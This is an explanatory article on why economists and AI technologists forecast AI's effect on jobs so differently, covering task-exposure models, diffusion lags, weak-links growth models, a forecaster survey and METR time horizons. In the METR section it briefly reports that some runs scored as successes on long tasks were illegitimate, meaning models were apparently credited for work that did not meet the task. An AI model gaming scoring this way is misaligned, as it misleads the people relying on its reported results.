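# Why economists and AI technologists reason differently about AI and jobs

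## What do economists and AI technologists predict, and how far apart are they?

Economists and AI technologists (people who build AI or forecast its capabilities) have published very different forecasts of how AI will affect employment. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expected unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while displaced workers found new jobs. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports both figures and notes that US unemployment has stayed above 10% for an extended period only during the Great Depression.

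In *How will AI affect the US labor market*, Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace 6–7% of workers over about ten years and raise unemployment by 0.6 percentage points. By mid-2026 the bank's estimate had grown a little, to 15 million displaced workers, with unemployment rising by less than one point in any given year, the Miami Herald reported. Briggs cautions that these small numbers assume the losses spread over a decade, and that the damage would be much larger if the losses came early. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far.

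### Terms and measures

Much of the dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, including work that does not exist yet. Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a reference class, and how often, or how strongly, something happened in those cases the base rate. Forecasters who group AI with steam power, electricity and the computer get a base rate of painful adjustment without lasting mass unemployment, while those who think AGI belongs in no such group have to reason from what the machines can do.

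The forecasts also use two different measures of joblessness. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one. The labor force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. When an accountant loses her job and looks for another, unemployment rises and participation does not change. If she stops looking, she leaves the labor force, so participation falls and unemployment drops back. The unemployment rate could therefore return to normal after a few years even if a technology had permanently removed jobs. Participation also falls when the population ages, so a decline does not always mean that jobs have been lost.

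### Forecasts of growth

Most formal forecasts are about economic growth and cover jobs only indirectly. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collected fourteen of them in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). In his summary, most economists predict 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, and most AI insiders predict 3 to 30. Over ten years, an extra 0.1 points a year would make an economy about 1% larger than it would otherwise have been, while an extra 30 points would make it about thirteen times as large.

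Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, has the lowest estimate in the collection, 0.07 percentage points a year. Goldman's economists estimate 1.5 points. Two other figures are far higher. A scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI automates all work within twenty years, gives 18 points, and a model built by researchers at the institute Epoch gives 30. Ege Erdil, the Epoch model's lead author, does not expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

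These figures are not strictly comparable because Acemoglu's refers to total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined), Goldman's to output per worker, and Epoch's to world output. The different measures cannot explain a gap this large, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences. None of the fourteen entries includes a forecast of the unemployment rate, and rapid growth need not mean unemployment. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, everyone stays employed and wages collapse.

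### A survey that separates AI progress from its effects

Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, the two sides reason alike about how an economy would absorb very capable AI but differ over whether such AI is coming. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues quote and test that conclusion in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organizations, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the US public. Respondents forecast the economy of 2030 and 2050 on their overall beliefs, and then again on the assumption of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The scenarios describe what AI can do, leaving respondents to judge how widely anyone would use it:

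- With slow progress, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, it handles almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can assist in any home or factory.

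A capability counted only if AI could match the cost and reliability of a person today. Even the rapid scenario falls somewhat short of AGI in the broad sense, because it covers only most tasks and excludes work that does not exist yet.

Economists and AI experts barely differ on the pace of AI progress or on near-term growth. Economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 a 61% chance, including 14% for rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same survey, puts the AI experts' figure for moderate or rapid progress at 62%. The median forecast for annual growth in the years to 2030 was 2.5% among economists, AI experts and superforecasters, and 2.4% among the public, compared with a recent average of 2.4%. Economists explained these muted forecasts mostly by noting that earlier technologies took decades to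 spread.

Differences open up over the long run, and only on the assumption of rapid progress:

| Median forecast for 2050, rapid progress | Around 2025 | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Labor's share of output | 55.5% | 45% | 40% |

The survey's unemployment forecasts of 6 or 8% are far below Amodei's 10–20%, but respondents also expect a smaller share of adults to be working or looking for work. Together, the median forecasts for participation and unemployment imply that about 52% of adults would have a job in 2050 according to the economists, and about 50% according to the AI experts, compared with about 60% now. (This is rough arithmetic, since the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same people.) Unemployment of 20% at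 today's participation rate would also leave about 50% of adults in work. The AI experts therefore allow for a fall in employment about as large as in Amodei's worst case, but over twenty-five years instead of five, and only in a scenario to which the median AI expert gives a 15% chance.

AI would cause only part of the forecast decline in labour force participation. Karger and colleagues compare economists' forecasts of 2050 participation under rapid AI progress (55.0%) and slow progress (59.2%). The difference of 4.2 points corresponds to about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million lost jobs. Ageing and other trends account for the rest of the decline.

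### Splitting the disagreement into parts

To find out what respondents disagree about, the researchers analyzed the variance of the forecasts, a measure of spread that can be split into parts that add up to the total. Each respondent had given a low, a middle and a high value for an outcome such as growth (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles), once overall and once assuming rapid progress. The researchers first fitted a probability curve to each set of three values.

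A respondent's overall forecast has to be a weighted average of what they expect with and without rapid progress. If *p* is the probability they give to rapid progress, then

E[Y] = p · E[Y | rapid] + (1 − p) · E[Y | slow or moderate].

The last expectation is the only unknown here, so the researchers could solve for it. They derived the corresponding variance in the same way. For some respondents this variance came out negative, which is impossible, so they dropped those forecasts. The paper gives inconsistent ranges for the share of economists' forecasts dropped, 11 to 21% in the main text and 6 to 16% in the appendix.

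Next they pooled everyone's curves and split the total variance of the outcome Y. With R for the scenario and I for the individual forecaster, it has four parts:

- E[V(Y | R, I)] is a person's own uncertainty about the outcome within a single scenario.
- E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] is disagreement about effects: how far people's average forecasts differ when they assume the same scenario.
- E[V(E[Y | R] | I)] is the spread that arises because each person is unsure which scenario will occur.
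- V(E[E[Y | R] | I]) is disagreement about AI progress: the spread that arises because people give the scenarios different probabilities.

The appendix gives an invented example of what the result would look like if Cunningham were right. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth with it and 2% without. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth with it and 2.4% without. Their disagreement about AI progress makes up 11% of the total variance, and their disagreement about its effects on growth makes up only 3%.

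The real forecasts came out the other way round:

| Share of variance in 2050 forecasts | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement about effects | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, economists | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Growth, AI experts | 65.1% | 31.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Participation, economists | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
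| Participation, AI experts | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Unemployment, economists | 73.7% | 25.3% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Unemployment, AI experts | 69.1% | 30.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from each respondent's own uncertainty, even in a scenario they have agreed to assume. The exception is AI experts' forecasts of labor force participation, where disagreement between respondents is larger than their individual uncertainty. In every row, disagreement about the effects of capable AI is dozens of times larger than disagreement about its arrival.

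The researchers also conclude that disagreement within each group is larger than the difference between the groups. The standard deviation of 2050 growth forecasts is 2.17 points for economists, 2.29 for AI experts and 2.24 for the two combined. The combined figure supports their conclusion, because it would be higher than either group's if economists and AI experts held clearly separate views.

There are several reasons to be cautious about using this survey as evidence against Cunningham, and the first is who answered it. The team contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (about 3%) completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. After eligibility checks, 121 remained. Only two of the economists came from the pool of well-known names. Reweighting the economists by experience and region changed the results little, but no reweighting can correct for opinions that made people more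 or less willing to take part. Of the 52 AI experts, 25 work in policy, so the survey's evidence on people who build AI comes from the other 27.

In a sample like this one, the method can also attribute only a little of the variance to disagreement about AI progress. That part of the variance scales with how much people's probabilities of rapid progress differ, multiplied by the square of the gap between the average forecasts with and without it. For economists' 2030 growth forecasts, the gap is only about one percentage point. Among people who expected AI to add 20 points, the same disagreement about rapid progress would add far more variance. Cunningham's AI insiders, who expect 3 to 30 points, seem to be largely missing from the survey, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not capture the most extreme views.

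Respondents may also have pictured the rapid scenario differently from one another. It combines office work with robotics and has no upper limit, so one person could imagine AI that barely meets the scenario's criteria and another could imagine something close to AGI. The calculation would count this disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The researchers think the problem is small, because people who departed from the scenario in their written explanations mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They also note that the survey page displayed historical data prominently, which may have biased forecasts toward the past.

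Opinion about AI was already changing when the survey closed in February 2026. That month, a separate panel of experts answered a shortened version of the questions. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the figure in the main survey. Yet the same economists' median forecast for growth by 2030 under rapid progress was 3.0%, slightly below the main survey's 3.3%. The two samples differ, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but it fits the view that economists can come to expect faster AI progress without changing their economic forecasts much.

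On balance, the survey is good evidence that Cunningham's claim doesn't describe typical economists and AI professionals, but it is much weaker evidence about the few people whose forecasts started the argument.

### Groups that overlap

Whether someone is an economist or a technologist does not reliably predict their view. Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic, expects an upheaval that may leave societies only a few years to adapt. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are computer scientists, expect AI to change the economy slowly, over decades. Economists also disagree about whether AI will increase or reduce the number of jobs. When the Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists in June 2026, eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

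A month later members of both groups signed a common statement, "We Must Act Now", which Korinek and Cunningham organized with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal. More than 200 people signed at first, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the number was approaching 2,000 within days. The signers included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Google DeepMind chief scientist Jeff Dean, and Acemoglu, whose growth forecast is the lowest in Cunningham's collection.

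The wording of the four-sentence statement helps explain how they could all agree. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes its central claims: AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, with large-scale job displacement among the risks. Someone who thinks this outcome is unlikely can sign the statement as readily as someone who expects it by 2030.

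## How do economists forecast AI's effect on jobs?

Economists usually start from totals that change slowly and ask what it would take to change them. US income per person, for example, has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electric power, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived without changing that long-run rate, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth stayed near 2%. The Stanford economist Chad Jones suggests in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth would have slowed without such inventions. If so, AI might only keep it at 2% for a while longer.

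An economist using this approach can accept that AI will improve quickly and still ask how much of the economy's work it affects, how soon firms will use it well, and how much the remaining work will limit the overall effect. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey mostly cited slow adoption.

Most of the resulting calculations are about productivity, which is only indirectly linked to jobs. If firms replaced a tenth of their workers and produced as much as before, output per worker would rise by 11%, so rapid displacement should be visible in the productivity figures. Total factor productivity (TFP) is a weaker guide to job losses because it also counts the cost of the machines. If firms replaced workers with machines that were only slightly cheaper, many people could lose their jobs for a very small gain in TFP.

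### Task exposure

A radiologist reads scans, but also talks to patients and advises other doctors. Economists therefore split jobs into tasks and estimate which of them AI could do or speed up substantially. The best-known calculation of this kind is the one behind Daron Acemoglu's very low growth forecast. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from scores by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4 classify 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a database of US occupations. The scores show how much of each task AI could affect, in steps of 25%, and allow for software that developers might later build on top of language models. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if the score is above 50%. The rest of the calculation has four steps:

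1. Weighting occupations by their total wages, he finds that about 20% of US work is exposed.
2. A separate study of computer vision estimated that AI could profitably take over 23% of exposed vision tasks within ten years. Acemoglu applies that figure to all exposed tasks, which leaves 4.6% of work (0.20 × 0.23).
3. He puts the saving in labor costs at 27%. This is the average from two experiments, in which AI sped up writing by 40% and customer service by 14%.
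4. Labor makes up 53.5% of costs in the affected industries, so the saving in total costs is 14.4% (0.27 × 0.535).

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in TFP of 0.66% over ten years. The often-quoted figure of 0.71% comes from an earlier working paper and corresponds to a labor share of about 57%. Acemoglu considers 0.66% an upper limit, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He expects much smaller savings on tasks where success is hard to measure and depends on context, which lowers the estimate to 0.53%.

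Goldman Sachs uses exposure to forecast AI's effect on jobs more directly. According to Cunningham's summary of its 2023 report, AI is likely to replace workers in jobs where at least half the tasks are exposed, and to assist them where the share is 10–49%. By that rule, AI would replace 7% of US workers, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected. These figures depend heavily on the 50% cutoff, but the exposure scores don't show that a job disappears once half its tasks are exposed.

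Economists who use Acemoglu's method with other inputs get quite different answers. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses his framework but counts a wider range of occupations. It estimates that 40% of GDP is exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's share, and that AI will raise productivity by 1.5% by 2035. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who read the same kind of evidence more optimistically, estimate a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, which is about what Acemoglu expects over ten years.

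In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) objects more fundamentally that Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, effectively assumes AI will stop improving. This is a little unfair to Acemoglu, whose exposure scores allow for future software and who also tries a scenario with rapidly falling costs, which yields about 0.9%. But it describes his cost savings well, because the writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5 and he applies results from tools of that generation to a whole decade.

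Changing the inputs shows the effect of this choice. Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of work is exposed, that AI can profitably do 80% of it, and that the saving in labor costs is 50%. With the same labor share, the same formula gives a TFP gain of about 11% over the decade, or roughly one percentage point a year, which is sixteen times Acemoglu's result.

Some technologists' forecasts lie beyond the reach of the formula altogether. With exposure, profitability and labor savings all set to 100%, it gives 53.5% over ten years, or about 4.4% a year, far below the 30% growth in Epoch's model. The limit comes from the theorem that Acemoglu relies on. Hulten's theorem covers competitive economies in which doubling all inputs doubles output, and it states that

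change in TFP = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of GDP × the productivity gain in that task).

The sum leaves out the effects of workers and capital moving between tasks. This omission is harmless for small changes because, in a competitive economy, resources are already where they earn the most, so moving a few of them gains almost nothing. Large changes alter the shares themselves, and the approximation becomes inaccurate. If the cost of everything halved, the same resources would produce twice as much, a gain of 100%, but Acemoglu's calculation would record 50%. The calculation can also overstate gains. When a single task becomes extremely cheap, people spend a smaller part of their income on it, and further improvements matter less and less.

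Acemoglu also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up science, because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. Technologists who forecast very rapid growth often assume this will happen, so his estimate can't settle whether they are right. It does show that if AI only makes existing office work cheaper, it would need to be far better than the tools of 2023 to have a large effect on the economy.

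### Diffusion lags

New technologies have tended to raise productivity only long after they first worked. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, but electricity took about fifty years to transform factories and cities. At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Computers likewise called for changes to procedures, training and the division of work between departments.

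While a firm is reorganizing, it pays for the new technology and gets little extra output, so productivity stays flat or dips before it rises. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. Acemoglu cites a prediction that the flat part lasts at least twenty years for digital technologies. His 0.66% estimate does not include such a delay, which is another reason he regards it as an upper limit. Other forecasters borrow adoption curves from earlier technologies. Penn Wharton Budget Model bases its curve on the commercial web and cloud computing, and projects that AI's contribution to annual growth will peak in 2032 at 0.2 percentage points.

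AI use among US firms is rising quickly. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and the share using AI to produce goods or services grew from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. On the new question, use rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). These are shares of businesses, most of which are small. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure was 40.7% (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

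For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected productivity at their own firms to rise by 1.4% and employment to fall by 0.7%. Employees in the same project expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

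Economists would expect such figures early in a J-curve, but they would also expect them if AI were less useful than its makers believe, and adoption data alone can't distinguish the two. Timing is also a problem because, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out, AI's capabilities change so fast that its likely effects change while researchers are still measuring the old ones.

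Technologists respond to the historical comparison by arguing that AI may speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, a capable AI system could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, map out new procedures and train the staff. If it could also take instructions as a remote employee does, firms would have less to reorganize. This argument seems right for technical delays, but it is less convincing for delays caused by regulation, legal liability or managers who don't yet trust the system. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still a work in progress more than twenty years after a well-known 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

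### Weak links

Even after firms have fully adopted AI, the tasks it can't do may limit what they produce. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have built the most detailed model of this problem. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a collection of tasks that are all necessary, with total output

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below one, as Jones and Tonetti assume, a shortage of any single task limits total output, however plentiful the others are. Economists often illustrate this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because of a brittle rubber seal.

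The arithmetic is simplest when σ is one-half, because the economy then behaves like a process with several stages, one after another. Suppose that AI becomes unlimitedly productive at tasks worth half of output, and that the workers in the other tasks carry on as before. Half of the process now takes no time, so output doubles. If the tasks are worth nine-tenths of output, only a tenth of the process is left and output rises tenfold. In general, unlimited productivity in tasks with a share s of output multiplies the total by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The results depend heavily on σ:

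| Tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive labor (one-third) | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| Half of output | +35% | 2 times | 8 times |
| Nine-tenths of output | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

These figures leave labor in place. If the workers whose tasks AI took over moved into the remaining tasks, output would rise further.

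Nobody knows the value of σ for the whole economy with much confidence. Acemoglu uses about 0.5. Jones and Tonetti did the same in their January 2026 draft, then switched to 0.3 in March.

Jones and Tonetti forecast with a model in which automation spreads over time. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than workers, and the higher output funds more research, which improves the machines further. They set the pace using their estimate that machines in the US private sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at a given task. They attribute most past growth to moving more tasks to machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, they calculate, the private sector would have lost at least 87% of its total factor productivity growth up to 2023.

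If AI continues this pattern, growth rises slowly, to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. In a second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite around 2060, a sign that the model has broken down. The weak-links model therefore allows the kind of growth that technologists expect, but produces slow growth when automation proceeds at its historical pace.

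That pace is the least certain part of the estimate. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and workers in the private sector shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is still preliminary, and its numbers have changed between versions. In the January draft, the gain in income by 2060 was 19%, and Jones put growth in the fast scenario at 13% by 2040 in slides from May.

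Automation's effect on workers depends heavily on whether it is ever complete. If it is only partial, the remaining tasks become scarce relative to everything else, and people who can do them earn more. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. By this reasoning, automating 75% of a job can raise its pay, while automating all of it lowers pay. Jones and Tonetti's simulations show the same pattern for the whole economy. Labor's share of income eventually approaches 100% if 3% of tasks can never be automated, but falls to zero if machines can do everything. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth is nearly identical in the two cases for the next 75 years, so economists could learn little from steady growth about which case lies ahead.

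Software development is an early test, because AI use is further advanced there than almost anywhere else. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces there were more new apps but no increase in their total use.

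Demirer and colleagues favor the explanation that people still have to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate the elasticity between AI output and human effort at 0.25, even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume. This is good evidence that weak links matter now in one industry. However, the data exclude most software that companies write for their own use, and a count of releases misses any growth in what each release contains. The evidence also can't show how long people will be needed for review and publishing decisions. Demirer and colleagues note that the constraint could loosen if AI produced code that needed less review.

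### Objections to the weak-links model

In March 2026, Dominic Coey responded to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He argued that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, and that it would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. He also objected to how it treats innovation. Jones and Tonetti assume a single stock of ideas that improves productivity across all tasks at once, but Coey expects that companies would aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them back, because that would be most profitable. A single stock of ideas also omits AI research that improves AI itself and so speeds up further research.

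Coey also doubts that estimates from past decades still apply. The model assumes a fixed relationship between research and new ideas, but AI might change that relationship by making it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work. The March version partly addresses this objection by adding the computer-industry scenario, though its numbers still come from the past.

His other proposals concern labor. In the model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task. Coey suggests having people and AI do the hardest tasks together, so that better AI would make the remaining workers more productive and the weak links less weak. He would also add "digital workers", whose number grows with investment, because the slow growth of the human workforce is the main limit on growth in the model. This addition may change the model less than it appears to, since machines can already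 take over any task they do more cheaply, but it would affect how soon they take over the remaining tasks. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them, and he offers no forecast of his own.

A technologist's version of the same argument does include numbers. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The blogger accepts that weak links exist but thinks they will soon have little to do with human labor, and that energy, for instance, will limit growth instead. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks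 matter for growth, and believes the model would produce his forecast if it included that date. He thinks he and Jones disagree almost entirely about when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person.

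## How do AI technologists forecast AI's effect on jobs?

Technologists usually start from what AI systems can do today and how fast that is changing. Many consider earlier inventions a poor guide because AI differs in speed and breadth. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, for example, Dario Amodei argues that earlier machines replaced a narrow range of human abilities, mostly over decades, while AI is improving within a few years at nearly every kind of mental work. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei describes AI in the essay as a "general labor substitute for humans" that will displace less skilled workers first and more skilled ones later.

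Spelled out, the forecast has four steps:

1. AI's abilities rise along trends that researchers can measure.
2. Those trends continue for several more years.
3. They lead to systems that can do most cognitive work.
4. Employers use those systems in place of people.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the conclusion is less certain than any single step. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, the conclusion would have a 41% chance.

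The main reason to expect the trends to continue is that companies keep investing more in AI. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, cites an estimate that the computing power used for training doubles every six months. That growth can't continue forever, but the post reports no sign of investment slowing. The LessWrong forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) uses a sizable share of computing budgets. AI that speeds up AI research could offset that slowdown.

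The best argument that employers will switch to AI is its falling price. According to Windows on Theory, the cost of a given level of AI ability has been falling at least tenfold a year. If that continued, a task that AI could do this year for about the same price as a worker would cost at most a hundredth as much two years later.

### METR's time horizon

The capability trend that technologists cite most often comes from METR, which measures how long a software task can be before an AI system becomes likely to fail at it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system on every task six times and fits a curve of roughly this form:

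P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one-half, so METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since picked up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time after 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

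The test can no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Metavert reports that METR judged leading models likely to have a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three to four hours.

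An extrapolation can start from those figures. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings. At 129 days each, seven doublings take about 900 days. Counting from May 2026, the results are:

| Success rate | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Horizon reaches one working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 104 days | May 2028 |
| 50% | 16 hours | 129 days | October 2028 |
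| 50% | 16 hours | 158 days | May 2029 |
| 50% | 16 hours | 7 months | mid-2030 |
| 80% | 3.5 hours | 129 days | August 2029 |

These dates help explain why technologists talk about the next few years. They all fall before or very close to May 2030, when the five years in Amodei's warning end. On the 129-day trend, the horizon would have passed a 40-hour week in late October 2026, but METR's current tasks are too short to confirm whether it has.

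A model's 50% horizon can be much longer than the tasks it completes reliably. If its horizons are 16 hours at 50% and 3.5 hours at 80%, β is about 0.9, and the same curve predicts 99% success only on tasks of about six minutes. This figure is only illustrative. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because a few faulty tasks could change it greatly, though it expects the trend at high reliability to look similar. How much reliability matters depends on the work. A programmer who can test code automatically may find a tool useful even if it fails half the time, but a lawyer who has to reread every page may save no time.

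The 50% success rate also averages over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Metavert also reports that METR found at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate.

METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them. The human completion times it uses are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be much faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered areas beyond software, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas but very different horizon lengths, and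 it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Windows on Theory shows how time horizons might translate into effects on jobs. It assumes that the share of an industry's tasks lasting at least a given time halves whenever that time doubles. Each doubling of AI's time horizon would then halve the share of tasks that AI can't do. If the horizon doubled every six months, AI would go from being able to do half of an industry's tasks to 31 out of 32, or 97%, in two years. The post calls its assumption about task lengths "very rough and not really justified", and notes that automation has instead been slow and steady over the past 80 years. The calculation also ignores how long firms take to adopt AI.

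### From tasks to paid projects

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed on Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

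In October 2025 the best AI agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The top score therefore doubled about four times in 13 months, a pace that can't last because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

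Some of the early improvement came from the way the researchers ran the models. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticized the work until it met that AI's standards. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. At a success rate of 15.8%, that implies a cost of up to $950 for each acceptable result, more than a freelancer would charge, since the projects were worth about $600 on average. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3%, the maximum would be about $360. These figures leave out the time the client would spend finding and rejecting failures, which could be considerable. When the researchers tried replacing the human judges with an AI, it rated the work of two newer models two to three times too favorably.

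The index also casts doubt on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI. Success rates don't fall for projects that take people longer, and if anything rise slightly. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but failed at tasks that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music. So a horizon of one working year in software would not mean that AI could do every shorter office task. This removes much of the support for the projected two-year rise from half of tasks to 97%.

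### From projects to jobs

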